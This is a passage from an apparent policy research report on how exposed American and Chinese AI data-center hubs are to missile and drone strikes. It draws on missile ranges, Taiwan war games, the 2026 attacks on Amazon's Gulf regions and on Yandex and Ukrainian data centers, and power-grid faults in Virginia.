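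American leaders might well wait for the missiles to land. A small attack couldn't destroy the nuclear-armed submarines at sea, so the United States could still retaliate if the warheads turned out to be nuclear. This makes an immediate nuclear response less likely, but the danger remains because the decision would depend on a few people staying calm with little time and poor information.

Governments can also confuse nuclear and conventional weapons long before a launch. Acton (2020) argues in *Is It a Nuke?* that this may be more dangerous than confusion about a missile in flight, partly because it can last much longer and give governments time to act on a mistake. A country might bomb launchers it believes are conventional and destroy part of its rival's nuclear force. Or it might mistake a conventional weapon for a nuclear one and conclude that its rival is preparing a nuclear attack.

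Past cases support Acton's emphasis. In 1962 the Soviet Union shipped about eighty coastal-defense cruise missiles to Cuba, along with nuclear warheads for them. American intelligence spotted the missiles but judged them conventional, so American invasion plans seriously underestimated what the defenders could do. In 2017 North Korea described exercises by American B-1B bombers as nuclear drills, more than twenty years after those aircraft lost their nuclear role. By contrast, Acton finds no case since Hiroshima in which a country misjudged a warhead already in flight.

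China has kept its nuclear and conventional missiles in separate brigades, which should make them easier to tell apart. But Acton warns that different versions of the same missile may share deployment areas, and that China's efforts to hide its launchers in a crisis would make them harder to identify.

One of Acton's reasons for worrying less about missiles in flight has weakened since 2020, when only the United States and Russia could launch a nuclear response before incoming warheads exploded. China is now building a similar capability. *The Pentagon's New China Report* (Erickson, 2025) highlights the Department of War's account of Chinese satellites that can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command center within three to four minutes. China's leaders could therefore face the same rushed decision about whether to launch if American missiles were heading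 toward China.

Governments could reduce the risk. Acton recommended that the United States, China and Russia agree not to acquire intercontinental missiles that could be either nuclear or conventional, and that they tell each other what role each of their weapons has. China has since fielded such a missile, and it suspended arms-control consultations with the United States in April 2024. An article in 19FortyFive, a defense publication, suggests that careful communication and launch procedures could ease the problem without solving it. China told Washington in advance about its DF-31B launch. An attacker could similarly announce that its missiles were conventional, but the country under attack couldn't check this before they landed.

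Further tests would give governments practice with such warnings. Military Times' *First the coast guard, then an ICBM* (2026) reports that China tested another ICBM in 2026, which experts interpreted as an attempt to deter challenges to its territorial claims. A government that uses launches as threats relies on its rivals to interpret each one correctly.

### Drones from inside the country

The distances above assume that an attack starts outside the United States. An attacker inside the country can launch a drone near the target, so the distance to the coast or border doesn't matter. Ukraine used this approach against Russian bomber bases in June 2025, including one more than 4,000 km from Ukraine.

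Small drones carry much less explosive than missiles do, and an attacker would have to get people and equipment into the country without the police or intelligence services noticing. But small drones are cheap, and the attacker may be able to deny responsibility. ODNI warns that more countries are willing to use sabotage and other deniable attacks that stop short of war. Moving a campus from Virginia to Texas would not protect it from a drone launched a few kilometers away.

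## Which weapons can reach Chinese data centers?

In theory, American conventional missiles can reach every Chinese data-center hub if a bomber, ship or submarine gets close enough to launch them. Hohhot and Guiyang are about as far from the nearest sea as Memphis and Abilene, so their inland locations give them little more protection than the American sites have. The bigger difference is that the United States has allies, bases and launchers near China, while China has nothing comparable near the United States.

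### How far the hubs are from the sea

The table gives rounded distances from city centers, calculated with the same great-circle formula as for the American campuses. The second column leaves out the Bohai Sea, a gulf that China surrounds on three sides. Its entrance is only about 100 km wide, so American ships are unlikely to enter it during a war.

| City | Distance to the sea | Ignoring the Bohai Sea | Nearest land border | Nearest part of Japan or the Philippines |
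|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | under 50 km | under 50 km | 1,000 km (North Korea) | 700 km |
| Guangzhou | 120 km | 120 km | 570 km (Vietnam) | 900 km |
| Zhangjiakou | 310 km | 580 km | 410 km (Mongolia) | 1,500 km |
| Ulanqab | 450 km | 730 km | 300 km (Mongolia) | 1,600 km |
| Hohhot | 550 km | 840 km | 250 km (Mongolia) | 1,700 km |
| Guiyang | 590 km | 590 km | 390 km (Vietnam) | 1,700 km |
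| Zhongwei | 1,100 km | 1,300 km | 450 km (Mongolia) | 2,200 km |

Memphis is 540 km from the sea and Abilene 550 km, almost the same as Hohhot and Guiyang in the first column. If the Bohai Sea is not counted, Hohhot's distance from the sea falls between those of Columbus, Ohio, and South Bend, Indiana, and Zhongwei's matches Omaha's. Hohhot and Ulanqab, which have nearly all of Inner Mongolia's compute, average about 500 km from the sea with the Bohai counted and 785 km without it. The five largest American campuses average about 650 km.

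China also has a lot of compute much closer to the coast. Zhejiang and Jiangsu, the two provinces next to Shanghai, may have about a tenth of the country's AI compute. Northern Virginia, the most exposed of the big American regions, is 220 km from the ocean.

China's land borders matter less than the short distances to them suggest. Hohhot is only 250 km from Mongolia, but Mongolia lies between China and Russia, and the United States has no bases there or in Vietnam.

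The two countries differ most in the last column. Every city in the table is within about 2,200 km of Japan or the Philippines, both American treaty allies, while the largest American campuses are around 9,000 km or more from Chinese territory.

### What the United States can launch

*Is the United States Prepared for a War with China?*, a 2026 brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the American forces already in the region. The Navy's Seventh Fleet, based in Japan, typically has 50 to 70 ships and submarines. The Air Force has four fighter squadrons in Japan and more aircraft in South Korea. The United States also has forces in Guam and the Philippines.

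The best public survey of their long-range weapons is *Denial Without Disaster* (Cochran, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a study for the US Air Force by the research organization RAND. The table combines the study's ranges with later news. The dates for planned weapons are RAND's, and some may have slipped.

| Weapon | Launched from | Published range | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| JASSM-ER cruise missile | Aircraft | 1,000 km | In service |
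| JASSM-XR cruise missile | Aircraft | 1,800 km | Planned for 2024 |
| ARRW hypersonic missile | B-52 bombers | 1,600 km | Production contract in October 2026 |
| Tomahawk cruise missile | Ships and submarines | 1,600 km | In service |
| Conventional Prompt Strike hypersonic missile | Ships and submarines | 2,775 km | Planned for 2025 |
| Typhon, which fires Tomahawks | Ground | 1,600 km | Sent to Japan and the Philippines |
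| Dark Eagle hypersonic missile | Ground | 2,775 km | First unit ready in November 2026 |

The Tomahawk flies about as far as China's ground-launched cruise missiles, but it can threaten inland China because American ships and submarines already operate in the western Pacific.

Faster missiles cost much more. Cochran and colleagues put the JASSM-XR at about $1.5 million per missile and Dark Eagle at more than $40 million. *US Army's first hypersonic battery to be fully equipped by December* (Judson, 2025) reports that a full Dark Eagle battery has eight missiles. One load would therefore cost over $320 million. The Air Force's ARRW falls in between, at an estimated $15 to $18 million. RAND listed it as recently canceled, but the Air Force has since revived it with a $694 million production contract, as *Air Force launches next phase of hypersonic missile program with $694M contract* (Harper,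 2026) reported in October. At RAND's prices, the contract would buy at most 46 missiles.

The United States therefore has few of its longest-range missiles. A large campaign against inland China would depend mainly on slower cruise missiles, whose launchers have to get closer to their targets.

### A near hub and a far hub

Stand-off margins show roughly how close the launchers would have to come. The next table compares Zhangjiakou, the nearest of the inland cities, with Zhongwei, the farthest. It ignores the Bohai Sea, and the margins are again upper limits.

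| Weapon | Margin against Zhangjiakou | Margin against Zhongwei |
|---|---|---|
| JASSM-ER | 420 km | None (300 km short) |
| Tomahawk | 1,020 km | 300 km |
| JASSM-XR | 1,220 km | 500 km |
| Conventional Prompt Strike | 2,195 km | 1,475 km |

The range a missile needs depends on how far offshore China's air defenses keep the bombers. Cochran and colleagues assume that bombers would stay at least 400 km from the east coast, roughly the range of China's long-range surface-to-air missiles. They also consider an extreme case of 800 km. A JASSM-ER has just enough range to hit Zhangjiakou from 400 km offshore. A JASSM-XR could reach Zhongwei from 400 km but not from 800 km.

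RAND's results show the same pattern. RAND counted how many of 100 representative military sites in mainland China each missile could reach. Most of the sites were in the eastern third of the country, and none were data centers.

| Distance kept from the coast | JASSM-ER | JASSM-XR |
|---|---|---|
| 400 km | 55% | 79% |
| 800 km | 33% | 70% |

If aircraft had to launch from twice as far away, today's standard air-launched missile could reach two fifths fewer targets, while its longer-range successor could reach only about a tenth fewer. Better air defenses would therefore protect inland China well against the current missile but rather poorly against its successor.

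China's main land-based anti-ship cruise missile has a range of about 400 km, but the anti-ship version of its DF-26 ballistic missile can reach around 3,000 km. A ship close enough to hit even Zhangjiakou with a Tomahawk would be well inside the DF-26's range, which is why CSIS expects surface ships to be of limited use near China. It rates submarines much more highly because China still has serious difficulty finding them.

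Stealth bombers could get within range by flying into Chinese airspace. Cochran and colleagues expect the new B-21 to be better at this than the older B-2, and the Air Force plans to have more B-21s than B-2s. But CSIS thinks even the B-21 would generally fire long-range missiles from outside China's defenses.

### Ground launchers in Japan, the Philippines and Guam

Until 2019, a treaty with Russia banned the United States from having ground-launched missiles with a range between 500 and 5,500 km. The United States could field Typhon and Dark Eagle only after it withdrew from the treaty, which is why these deployments are so recent.

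Typhon first came to Japan for a short deployment in September 2025. The Insider's *Russia demands removal of U.S. Typhon missile systems from Japan* (2026) reports that it returned in June 2026 for two rounds of exercises, this time at a Japanese military base in Kyushu. Neither government has disclosed how many launchers came. Japan Today's *U.S. Typhon missile system to be stored at Okinawa air base* reports that the system was due to move to an American base in Okinawa around mid-October. Japan's defense minister said it would not stay there permanently and no unit would be stationed there to operate it.

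A Tomahawk fired from southern Japan could hit targets along much of China's eastern coast. But from the three Japanese bases that the United States has used or chosen for its Typhon launchers, it couldn't reach any of the five inland cities in the first table. The launchers therefore make data centers in the Yangtze River Delta more exposed but do little to threaten those in Inner Mongolia, Guizhou or Ningxia.

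The United States first deployed Typhon in the Philippines in 2024. In February 2026, *US to send more missile launchers to the Philippines despite China's alarm* (Gomez, 2026) reported plans for more launchers there. Tomahawks fired from the Philippines could reach Guangzhou but not Guiyang, which is about 1,700 km from the nearest Philippine territory.

Dark Eagle could change this. Lieutenant General Frank Lozano, who runs the Army's munitions programs, said in November 2026 that the first battery was "fully fielded", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Eastman (2026) reports in *Army: First Dark Eagle Hypersonic Battery is 'Ready to Go'* that the Army is working on a second and a third. The missile's published range is long enough to reach every inland city in the table from the nearest Japanese or Philippine territory. But the first battery is based in Washington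 State, so an ally would have to agree to host it before it could threaten those cities.

Guam is American territory, so the United States could launch Dark Eagle missiles from there without a foreign government's permission, but it's too far from China's data centers. Cochran and colleagues find that the missile could reach Taiwan from Guam but not the coast of mainland China. Forces News' *Much-delayed Dark Eagle hypersonic long-range missile ready to go, says US General* gives only a minimum range, "more than 1,700 miles", so the missile might reach a little of the coast. Hohhot and Zhongwei are far beyond that. Guam is more useful as a base for aircraft.

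### Allies can say no

Cochran and colleagues judged in 2023 that allies were unlikely to accept American ground-launched missiles. Japan has since allowed deployments, but only by calling each one temporary. The mayor of Kadena, the Okinawan town next to the base, demanded that the government drop a plan even to store the launchers, fearing that storage with no end date could become a permanent deployment (Xinhua's *Town in Japan's Okinawa protests planned storage of U.S. Typhon missile system* (2026)). Russia formally protested in September and wants the launchers out of Japan, whatever the terms of their deployment.

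Japan's consent to an exercise would not cover a wartime strike. Japan would also have to let American forces fight from their existing bases there. The National Interest's *U.S.-China War over Taiwan* takes this condition from a CSIS war game about defending Taiwan. A Japanese government might allow attacks on an invasion fleet but refuse attacks on Chinese cities, since China could retaliate against Japan.

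How much allied consent extends American reach depends on where the launchers go. In RAND's analysis, Typhon launchers in forward positions in Japan and the Philippines could reach 52% of the sample sites. Moving them to safer places in the same two countries cut this to 30% or less. The allies whose permission matters most are therefore also those China could hit most easily.

### Too few missiles and vulnerable bases

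Strikes on data centers would use missiles that the United States might also need against warships. In nearly two dozen CSIS war games about Taiwan, the United States typically used more than 5,000 long-range missiles in three weeks, according to Defense Daily. At the time, the Air Force had just over 4,000 missiles in the JASSM family. In the games, some types of missile ran out within the first week.

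The 2026 war with Iran made the shortage worse. CSIS reports that American forces used large numbers of Tomahawks and JASSMs, and that each takes about three years to produce. Some American officials deny that there is a shortage, and the exact inventories are secret. But CSIS argues that stocks were too low for a long war with China even before the fighting with Iran.

China would also attack the bases. The Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, modeled repeated missile strikes on runways in the Pacific. It found that they could stop American fighter operations from Japan for about the first 12 days of a war, and from Guam and other Pacific bases for nearly two days, according to The Washington Times (2024). CSIS adds that American forces in the region are still too concentrated and lack hardened shelters. Interceptors to defend the bases are also scarce, since the war with Iran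 may have used up more than half of the American stock of some types.

These losses would hurt fighters more than bombers. Bombers can fly from Australia or the United States, out of range of most Chinese conventional weapons, and they carry the missiles best able to reach the inland hubs. Even a very successful Chinese attack on American bases would therefore leave Inner Mongolia exposed to some degree.

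China's air defenses are the last obstacle. CSIS calls them formidable, especially early in a war, and they could keep aircraft away and shoot down some of the missiles. The slower missiles give defenders plenty of time to react. Cochran and colleagues calculate that an ordinary cruise missile would take about 96 minutes to travel 1,500 km, while a missile flying at nine times the speed of sound would take nine minutes.

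### Would the United States strike the mainland?

American leaders have considered bombing China before and decided against it. Cochran and colleagues describe two cases from the 1950s, when China had no nuclear weapons. During the Korean War, American officials discussed bombing Chinese bases but feared that the Soviet Union would join the war, and allies objected. In the 1958 crisis over islands held by Taiwan, Congress, the public and allies opposed striking the mainland. China can now retaliate with nuclear weapons, so a president has a stronger reason to hold back than in either of those crises.

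War games give more recent evidence. Cochran and colleagues surveyed several series of games about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, including 24 run by CSIS, and held their own workshop with Air Force officers. The American side carried out strikes on the mainland in about half of the games that allowed them. About half of those strikes were limited to a few coastal targets clearly linked to the invasion, such as ports where troops boarded ships.

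The players seldom planned to hit the mainland from the start. Some turned to it after running out of anti-ship missiles, because they still had missiles that could hit only land targets. Others wanted revenge. One organizer recalled that senior Air Force leaders were shocked and angry at losing air bases, and that after this happened a couple of times "the gloves came off". If these games are a good guide, the missile shortage could make mainland strikes more likely, even though it would leave fewer missiles for inland targets.

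No American team in these games deliberately attacked China's economic infrastructure or nuclear forces. Naval facilities and air bases came first, followed by targets such as headquarters, supply depots and radar sites. RAND's list of possible targets doesn't mention data centers, but most would probably fit best in its category of "strategic cost imposition", alongside energy infrastructure and military-industrial hubs. The players avoided that category because they feared escalation.

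This is only weak evidence that Chinese data centers would be safe. All the games were about Taiwan, where sinking the invasion fleet was the obvious priority, and none was about a race to build advanced AI. A government that believed AI was about to give its rival a decisive advantage would have a reason to attack data centers, and the players never had that reason. Military use could also change what kind of target a data center is, since one that helped direct Chinese forces would look more like a headquarters than a power plant.

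China might not recognize the distinction. Cochran and colleagues give the example of a railway that carries both troops and ordinary freight. The United States might bomb it to delay an invasion, but China might see the strike as an attack on its economy. Data centers would be even more ambiguous, because the same chips can serve an army and a shopping app. In one of the games, American strikes on a naval base accidentally hit facilities for nuclear-armed submarines, and the Chinese team warned that the Americans were close to a nuclear red line.

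China could also mistake a conventional cruise missile for a nuclear one, because American bombers carry both. The United States retired the conventional version of its older nuclear cruise missile in 2019, which should have made the two types easier to tell apart. But Cochran and colleagues expect the next nuclear cruise missile to be closer to the conventional JASSM-ER in size and stealth than the current one is.

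Several studies advise against relying on mainland strikes. CSIS concluded from its war games that the United States shouldn't attempt them, because of the military losses and the risk of nuclear war, according to Task & Purpose. Heim, Burdette and Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2024), in *Denial Is the Worst Except for All the Others*, argue for stopping an invasion instead of punishing China for it. Punishment needs targets valuable enough to change Beijing's mind but not so valuable that hitting them would lead to a disastrous escalation, and they doubt that anyone could reliably find this "sweet spot". *Reconsidering Attacks on Mainland China* warns that a president could have too few options in a crisis if the armed forces prepare mainly for mainland strikes. It also criticizes a 2016 RAND study for treating nuclear war as unlikely.

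American officials disagree about whether to strike mainland China in a war. *Mainland Strikes and U.S. Military Strategy Towards China* (Meyers, 2019) found that a Chinese attack on American forces would make strikes much more likely, and that limiting the targets would also increase support for them. Officials' views depended partly on their party, age, and attitudes toward Taiwan and China's nuclear weapons. Meyers advised planners to prepare for war both with and without mainland strikes, which is sensible because a particular president's decision is very hard to predict.

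## What have attacks on data centers in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine shown?

The attacks of 2026 showed that a few hundred kilometers of distance from the attacker does little to protect a data center from drones. Most services survived the loss of one site if the operator had others ready, but they usually failed when two or three were lost. The attackers seem to have aimed mainly at banking, communications and other ordinary services, though Ukraine also hit the sites that hold the AI supercomputers of Yandex, Russia's largest technology company.

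CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) cites a conservative count of 27 attacks on data centers by October 17, 2026, and notes that more followed. Ukrainian government data centers were already among Russia's first cruise-missile targets in 2022. But Iran was the first to physically attack a public cloud, where a company rents computers to all kinds of customers, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*.

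### Amazon's data centers in the Emirates and Bahrain

Amazon rents out its computers in cloud regions, which are groups of data centers in one part of the world, each divided into availability zones. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* describes the zones as physically separate data centers that can take over from one another after a fire or a power cut. Amazon's region in the United Arab Emirates has three zones. Customers can run the same application in several zones, and Amazon built its main storage service, S3, to keep working after the complete loss of one zone.

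This design protects against accidents, because separate buildings rarely fail together. If each of three zones were down 1% of the time, and their failures were independent, at least two would be down at once only about 0.03% of the time. But an enemy who can hit one zone can probably hit another, so failures in a war are not independent.

The first strike came at about 4:30 p.m. Emirates time on March 1 (4:30 a.m. Pacific), according to the public outage log of AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business. Objects hit a data center and started a fire, and firefighters shut off the power and the generators. RUSI puts the strike before sunrise, perhaps because someone mistook the Pacific time for local time.

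The backup design worked for the rest of that day. AWS reported that the fire didn't affect customers running their applications in several zones. But some network controls failed for hours, and new servers took longer to obtain because customers rushed into the other two zones.

New faults appeared at about 10 a.m. on March 2, more than 17 hours after the first strike, and AWS soon confirmed a power failure in a second zone. Customers could no longer start new servers anywhere in AWS's UAE region, and the S3 storage service and DynamoDB database began to return errors. Servers already running in the third zone mostly kept running. A zone in Bahrain developed faults within minutes of the second Emirati zone. RUSI dates all three hits to March 1, but the fault times in Amazon's log suggest that the second and third happened on March 2.

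Amazon later confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third, in Bahrain. It reported structural damage, power loss and, in some cases, water damage from fighting the fires.

The failures spread because many of Amazon's services depend on S3 and DynamoDB. Other databases, monitoring tools and a service for running small programs on demand couldn't recover until those two did. The console that customers use to manage their servers also failed for a time, when they needed it to move their data. Outside Amazon, the strikes disrupted payments, banking and consumer services.

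Amazon's estimates of the repair time grew from hours to months:

| Date | Emirates | Bahrain |
|---|---|---|
| March 1–2 | Several hours, then at least a day | Many hours, then at least a day |
| April 30 | Several months | Whole region offline, several months |
| September 15 | Data held only in the first zone lost for good | Data held only in this region lost for good |

Bahrain lost more because a second zone there also failed. w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) relayed a Reuters report of renewed disruption from drone activity in late March, but Amazon dates the loss of the second zone to April. The data loss in Bahrain covers the whole AWS region. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* understates the loss by attributing the unrecoverable data to two of the damaged facilities.

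Few customers seem to have lost everything. After the first hit in March, Amazon urged customers in Bahrain to move to other regions, and most did so before the second zone failed. The weeks between the two hits gave them time to save a lot of data that the backup design would not have protected. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Amazon is still working on the other two Emirati zones and plans its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

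### A bank in Tehran and Iran's list of targets

CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* describes a March 11 strike on a data center in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah. The site held salary data for Iran's army and its Revolutionary Guard Corps. The strike disrupted their pay and knocked out the bank's online services, at least for a while, so the bank probably had no backup ready to take over immediately. CSIS doesn't name the attacker, but Iran was at war with the United States and Israel. Tehran is roughly 600 km from the Persian Gulf and 1,500 km from Israel.

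On the same day, a news outlet affiliated with the Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 targets in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the Emirates. It named facilities of Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Google, Palantir, Nvidia and Oracle. Some of these were offices, so it was a list of American technology companies more than of data centers.

Iran has continued to threaten data centers in the Gulf. In October its security chief warned that they and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if the fighting resumed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Iran has also explicitly threatened Stargate UAE, a giant AI campus whose plans are now reportedly under review.

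### Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers

Kyiv is about 200 km from the nearest Russian territory, and Russia has struck the city throughout the war. In September 2026 Russia began hitting data centers there repeatedly. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) describes two attacks on office buildings that each contained a data center. On September 25 Russia damaged one belonging to the telecom company Datagroup, which kept all its services running from backup sites. On September 26 it hit one belonging to Cosmonova, which had to shut down, and several television channels went off the air.

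Backup sites could not protect the equipment in a data center that was hit. On October 19 a ballistic missile attack destroyed everything inside a Datagroup data center, and the company said it could not restore the site, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026).

The campaign also targeted mobile operators and UA-IX, a Ukrainian internet exchange point. LB.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news site, lists outages at banks, logistics companies, the national eHealth system and Diia, the government's app for public services. Ukrainian organizations responded by moving backups to the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Iran had attacked the same kind of American cloud services in the Gulf, but customers can choose cloud regions far from Russia.

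Russia says the data centers it hits in Ukraine are military targets. Sputnik's *Russian Armed Forces Hit 5 Ukrainian Data Centers* (2026), citing the Russian Defense Ministry, counts five strikes in October on data centers that it says supported Ukraine's army. One hit Ukrsibbank's data center in Kyiv, which the ministry claimed exchanged internet traffic to gather intelligence on Russian forces, according to the state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026). These claims come from one side in the war and are hard to check. Russia also hit several power plants and a major substation in the same overnight attack, which suggests that the strike on the data center was part of a wider campaign against Ukraine's infrastructure.

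### Ukrainian strikes on Yandex and Sberbank

Yandex runs search, email, payments, taxis and cloud computing for millions of Russians. Ukrainian drones hit three of its six data centers within four days. The table gives rounded distances from each city's center to the nearest part of Ukraine, so the drones probably flew farther.

| City | Distance from Ukraine | Date of strike | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
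| Sasovo | 550 km | October 8 | Complete shutdown |
| Kaluga | 300 km | October 9 | Several modules disabled |
| Vladimir | 600 km | October 11 | Complete shutdown |

Yandex coped fairly well with the first strike. *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the company moved work to its other sites but warned customers that they might not be able to create new cloud resources. An internet monitoring group found that connectivity on Yandex's network had fallen to about 70% of normal.

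After the third strike, Yandex said its remaining infrastructure was unstable and its cloud was in emergency mode. The Vladimir outage affected more than 80 of its cloud services, according to The Moscow Times' Russian service (2026). Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) describes people who couldn't access their money and others who couldn't order taxis in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. Some people with diabetes had trouble with services that monitor their blood sugar. Yandex had not restored normal operation by October 12.

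All three supercomputers that Yandex uses to train AI models are in data centers that Ukraine hit. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* that two of them are in Sasovo. It isn't clear how badly the strikes damaged the three machines. They use Nvidia's A100, an American chip from 2020, and the Council on Foreign Relations expects Russia to struggle to replace any it has lost.

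ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) reports that the strikes derailed AI research in Russia. The Council on Foreign Relations expects almost no effect on the global AI race, because Russia was already far behind. It cites a Kremlin-aligned university's estimate that Russia trails the United States and China by as much as three to five years. Both judgments can be right, since losing even a few old chips can badly hurt research in a country that can't easily buy new ones.

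Ukraine then hit a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal (2026) reports that Ukrainian drones attacked five large Russian data centers in the first 22 days of October. It also reports problems with banking apps and payment systems.

### What did distance buy?

Distance did little to protect these sites. Dubai, Abu Dhabi and Bahrain's capital are all roughly 150 to 250 km from the Iranian coast, well within range of Iran's drones. Sasovo and Vladimir are much farther from their attacker, about as far from Ukraine as Memphis, Abilene and Hohhot are from the sea. The data centers in both places shut down completely, while the one in Kaluga, the closest of the three Russian sites to Ukraine, lost only part of its equipment. Three strikes are too few to show that distance made no difference, but drones still got through 600 km of Russian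 territory and air defenses.

Memphis and Abilene are still much safer than Sasovo, because Ukraine can launch drones from its own land every night, while China would first have to bring a launcher near the American coast.

Distance helped more with backups, which need to be out of the attacker's range. That can mean putting them in another country. On March 2 Amazon advised its customers in the Emirates to recover their data in other regions, "ideally in Europe". Bahrain is more than 400 km from Dubai and Abu Dhabi, far enough to escape a local power cut or flood, but it would have been a poor choice because Iran could reach it too.

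Moving a data center away from a border also doesn't stop saboteurs. CEOBS mentions reports of an attempted arson at a data center in Vilnius, Lithuania, on October 18, and claims that Russia commissioned it. The target was more likely Starlink satellite equipment than the data center's servers, so this is only weak evidence of a threat to data centers outside war zones.

### What did spare capacity buy?

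Spare capacity usually kept services running after an operator lost one site. The table lists the cases where the operator or outside monitors reported what happened next.

| Operator | Sites lost | Effect on services |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Emirates | One of three zones | Little effect on customers using several zones |
| Amazon, Emirates | Two of three zones | No new servers, widespread errors |
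| Amazon, Bahrain | One zone | Other zones kept running |
| Amazon, Bahrain | Two zones | Whole region offline |
| Datagroup | One site | Services ran from backup sites |
| Cosmonova | One site | Television broadcasts interrupted |
| Yandex | One of six sites | Most work moved, with some outages |
| Yandex | Two of six sites, and part of a third | Emergency mode |

Yandex had lost between a third and a half of its capacity when its cloud went into emergency mode, assuming its six data centers were the same size. The disruption still reached shops, airports and foreign taxi users. Idle servers are expensive, so companies tend to keep only enough spare servers for the failures they expect, and few expect to lose several sites in a week.

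Yandex's AI was also more exposed than its number of sites suggested. Its ordinary services ran across six data centers, but according to the Council on Foreign Relations, only two of the sites Ukraine hit also did AI work. All three supercomputers were therefore at two sites, and Ukraine hit both within days.

AI training is harder to move than most cloud services because a company with a copy of its half-trained model still needs thousands of suitable chips that nobody else is using. A bank with a copy of its records abroad can start again on rented ordinary servers. Inference is easier to move piece by piece, but it also needs spare AI chips.

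Being able to buy replacements matters as much as having spares. Amazon is already replacing its damaged equipment in the Emirates, but Yandex can't simply order more Nvidia chips because of the restrictions that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. China has a milder version of this problem, since it makes its own AI chips but can't freely buy the best American ones.

### Were the attackers after AI?

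The attackers' public statements suggest that AI wasn't the main target. RUSI thinks Iran very likely hit Amazon's Emirati data centers on purpose, and says it may have wanted to scare investors away from the Gulf, interfere with American or Israeli military computing, or disrupt daily life. Iran could have had all three aims, and none of them depends on AI.

The military reason for attacking data centers is the weakest. The Revolutionary Guards said the attacks were meant to find out how the data centers supported enemy forces, which implies that they didn't know. RUSI agrees that Iran probably didn't know whether the sites hosted any military work. Cloud companies don't publish which data centers their customers use, and a customer can move its work to another region. An attacker can therefore only guess at the military effect of hitting a public cloud, but is sure to harm civilians.

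This uncertainty also matters legally. An armed force may attack a site that serves both soldiers and civilians only if the military benefit outweighs the harm to civilians. RUSI doubts that the strikes would meet that standard even if the data centers did host American or Israeli military work.

AI services failed in the Emirates. Amazon's log of affected services there includes Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models, and SageMaker, which they use to build their own. But it also lists well over a hundred other services, from email to databases, so the AI failures seem to have been a side effect of hitting a general-purpose cloud.

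Ukraine struck Yandex's data centers to retaliate and to apply economic pressure. Kyiv called the strikes a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers. *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) places them in a months-long campaign against infrastructure that large Russian businesses depend on. President Volodymyr Zelensky also welcomed a drop in the number of Russian bots on social media. One group of experts measured traffic at 49% of its usual level, but others soon disputed that the strikes had caused a decline.

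The Sberbank strike was probably not meant to disrupt customers, because the data center was unfinished and had none. Ukraine may have wanted to cost the bank money or to stop Russia from adding computing capacity. Iran has also threatened Stargate UAE, a campus built for AI. These two cases are the best evidence so far that attackers see value in hitting a country's future computing power, though neither proves that AI was the reason.

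### Why a war between the United States and China would be different

All of these attacks happened during wars that were already under way, and none was by one nuclear power on another. Ukraine hit Yandex even though Russia has nuclear weapons, so such weapons don't always protect a country's data centers. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and had been fighting a full-scale invasion for more than four years, with its own data centers under attack. If China or the United States struck the other's mainland, it would risk nuclear retaliation.

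The distances were also much shorter. In Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*, Joe Dominguez, who runs the American power company Constellation, asks who would insure a $20 billion facility in the Middle East that a $5,000 drone could take out. Drones that can fly hundreds of kilometers generally cost more than that, but still far less than a data center. However, none of them could cross the Pacific.

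The sites were also much smaller. Two of the Ukrainian data centers were inside office buildings, while Stargate Abilene is spread over about eight very large buildings. An attack that closed a Kyiv data center might leave most of such a campus standing. But a campus of that size holds far more AI compute than Yandex had in all its data centers, so even partial damage could destroy many more chips.

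Amazon's customers could also move to its working regions on several continents, and the Gulf was a small part of the company's business. If a war damaged many large American or Chinese campuses at once, every AI company would be looking for the same spare chips, and many of the places that helped customers in March could be under attack too.

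## What would a country lose if one region went down?

Losing a major region would disrupt online services immediately and interrupt some AI training runs. But if national compute was doubling every year and new chips kept arriving, the country would probably return to its earlier level of compute within about six months. A lasting cut in the supply of new chips would do much more damage.

### How one fault reaches many data centers

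On July 10, 2024, a part failed on a power line in Northern Virginia, and data centers drawing about 1,500 MW left the grid almost at once. The *Incident Review* from NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American power grids, found that the data centers had switched themselves to backup power and that the utility hadn't disconnected any of them. The line's protection worked as designed, but automatic attempts to restore the line caused six brief voltage dips. Many data centers have controls that count such dips and switch to backup power after several in a short time. About 1,260 MW stayed off the grid for hours because sites with these controls have to be switched back by hand.

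Two years later, a similar fault had a much larger effect. On July 22, 2026, about 3,800 MW of Virginia's data centers switched to backup power, the largest such event recorded by PJM, the regional grid operator. A mechanical failure on one line set off the first wave of nearly 3,000 MW. The sudden fall in demand raised the voltage, which made another 1,100 MW switch. Dominion's preliminary figures, in Wharton's *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026), put the combined peak demand of data centers around Loudoun and Prince William at about 6,400 MW. At least 60% of the area's data-center demand therefore left the grid within two minutes, and it returned within half an hour.

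The data centers were designed to keep running on batteries and generators, so these events are weak evidence of what users would lose in a real blackout. But they show that sites with different owners can react together to one fault. In a long power cut, those sites would also all need generator fuel at the same time.

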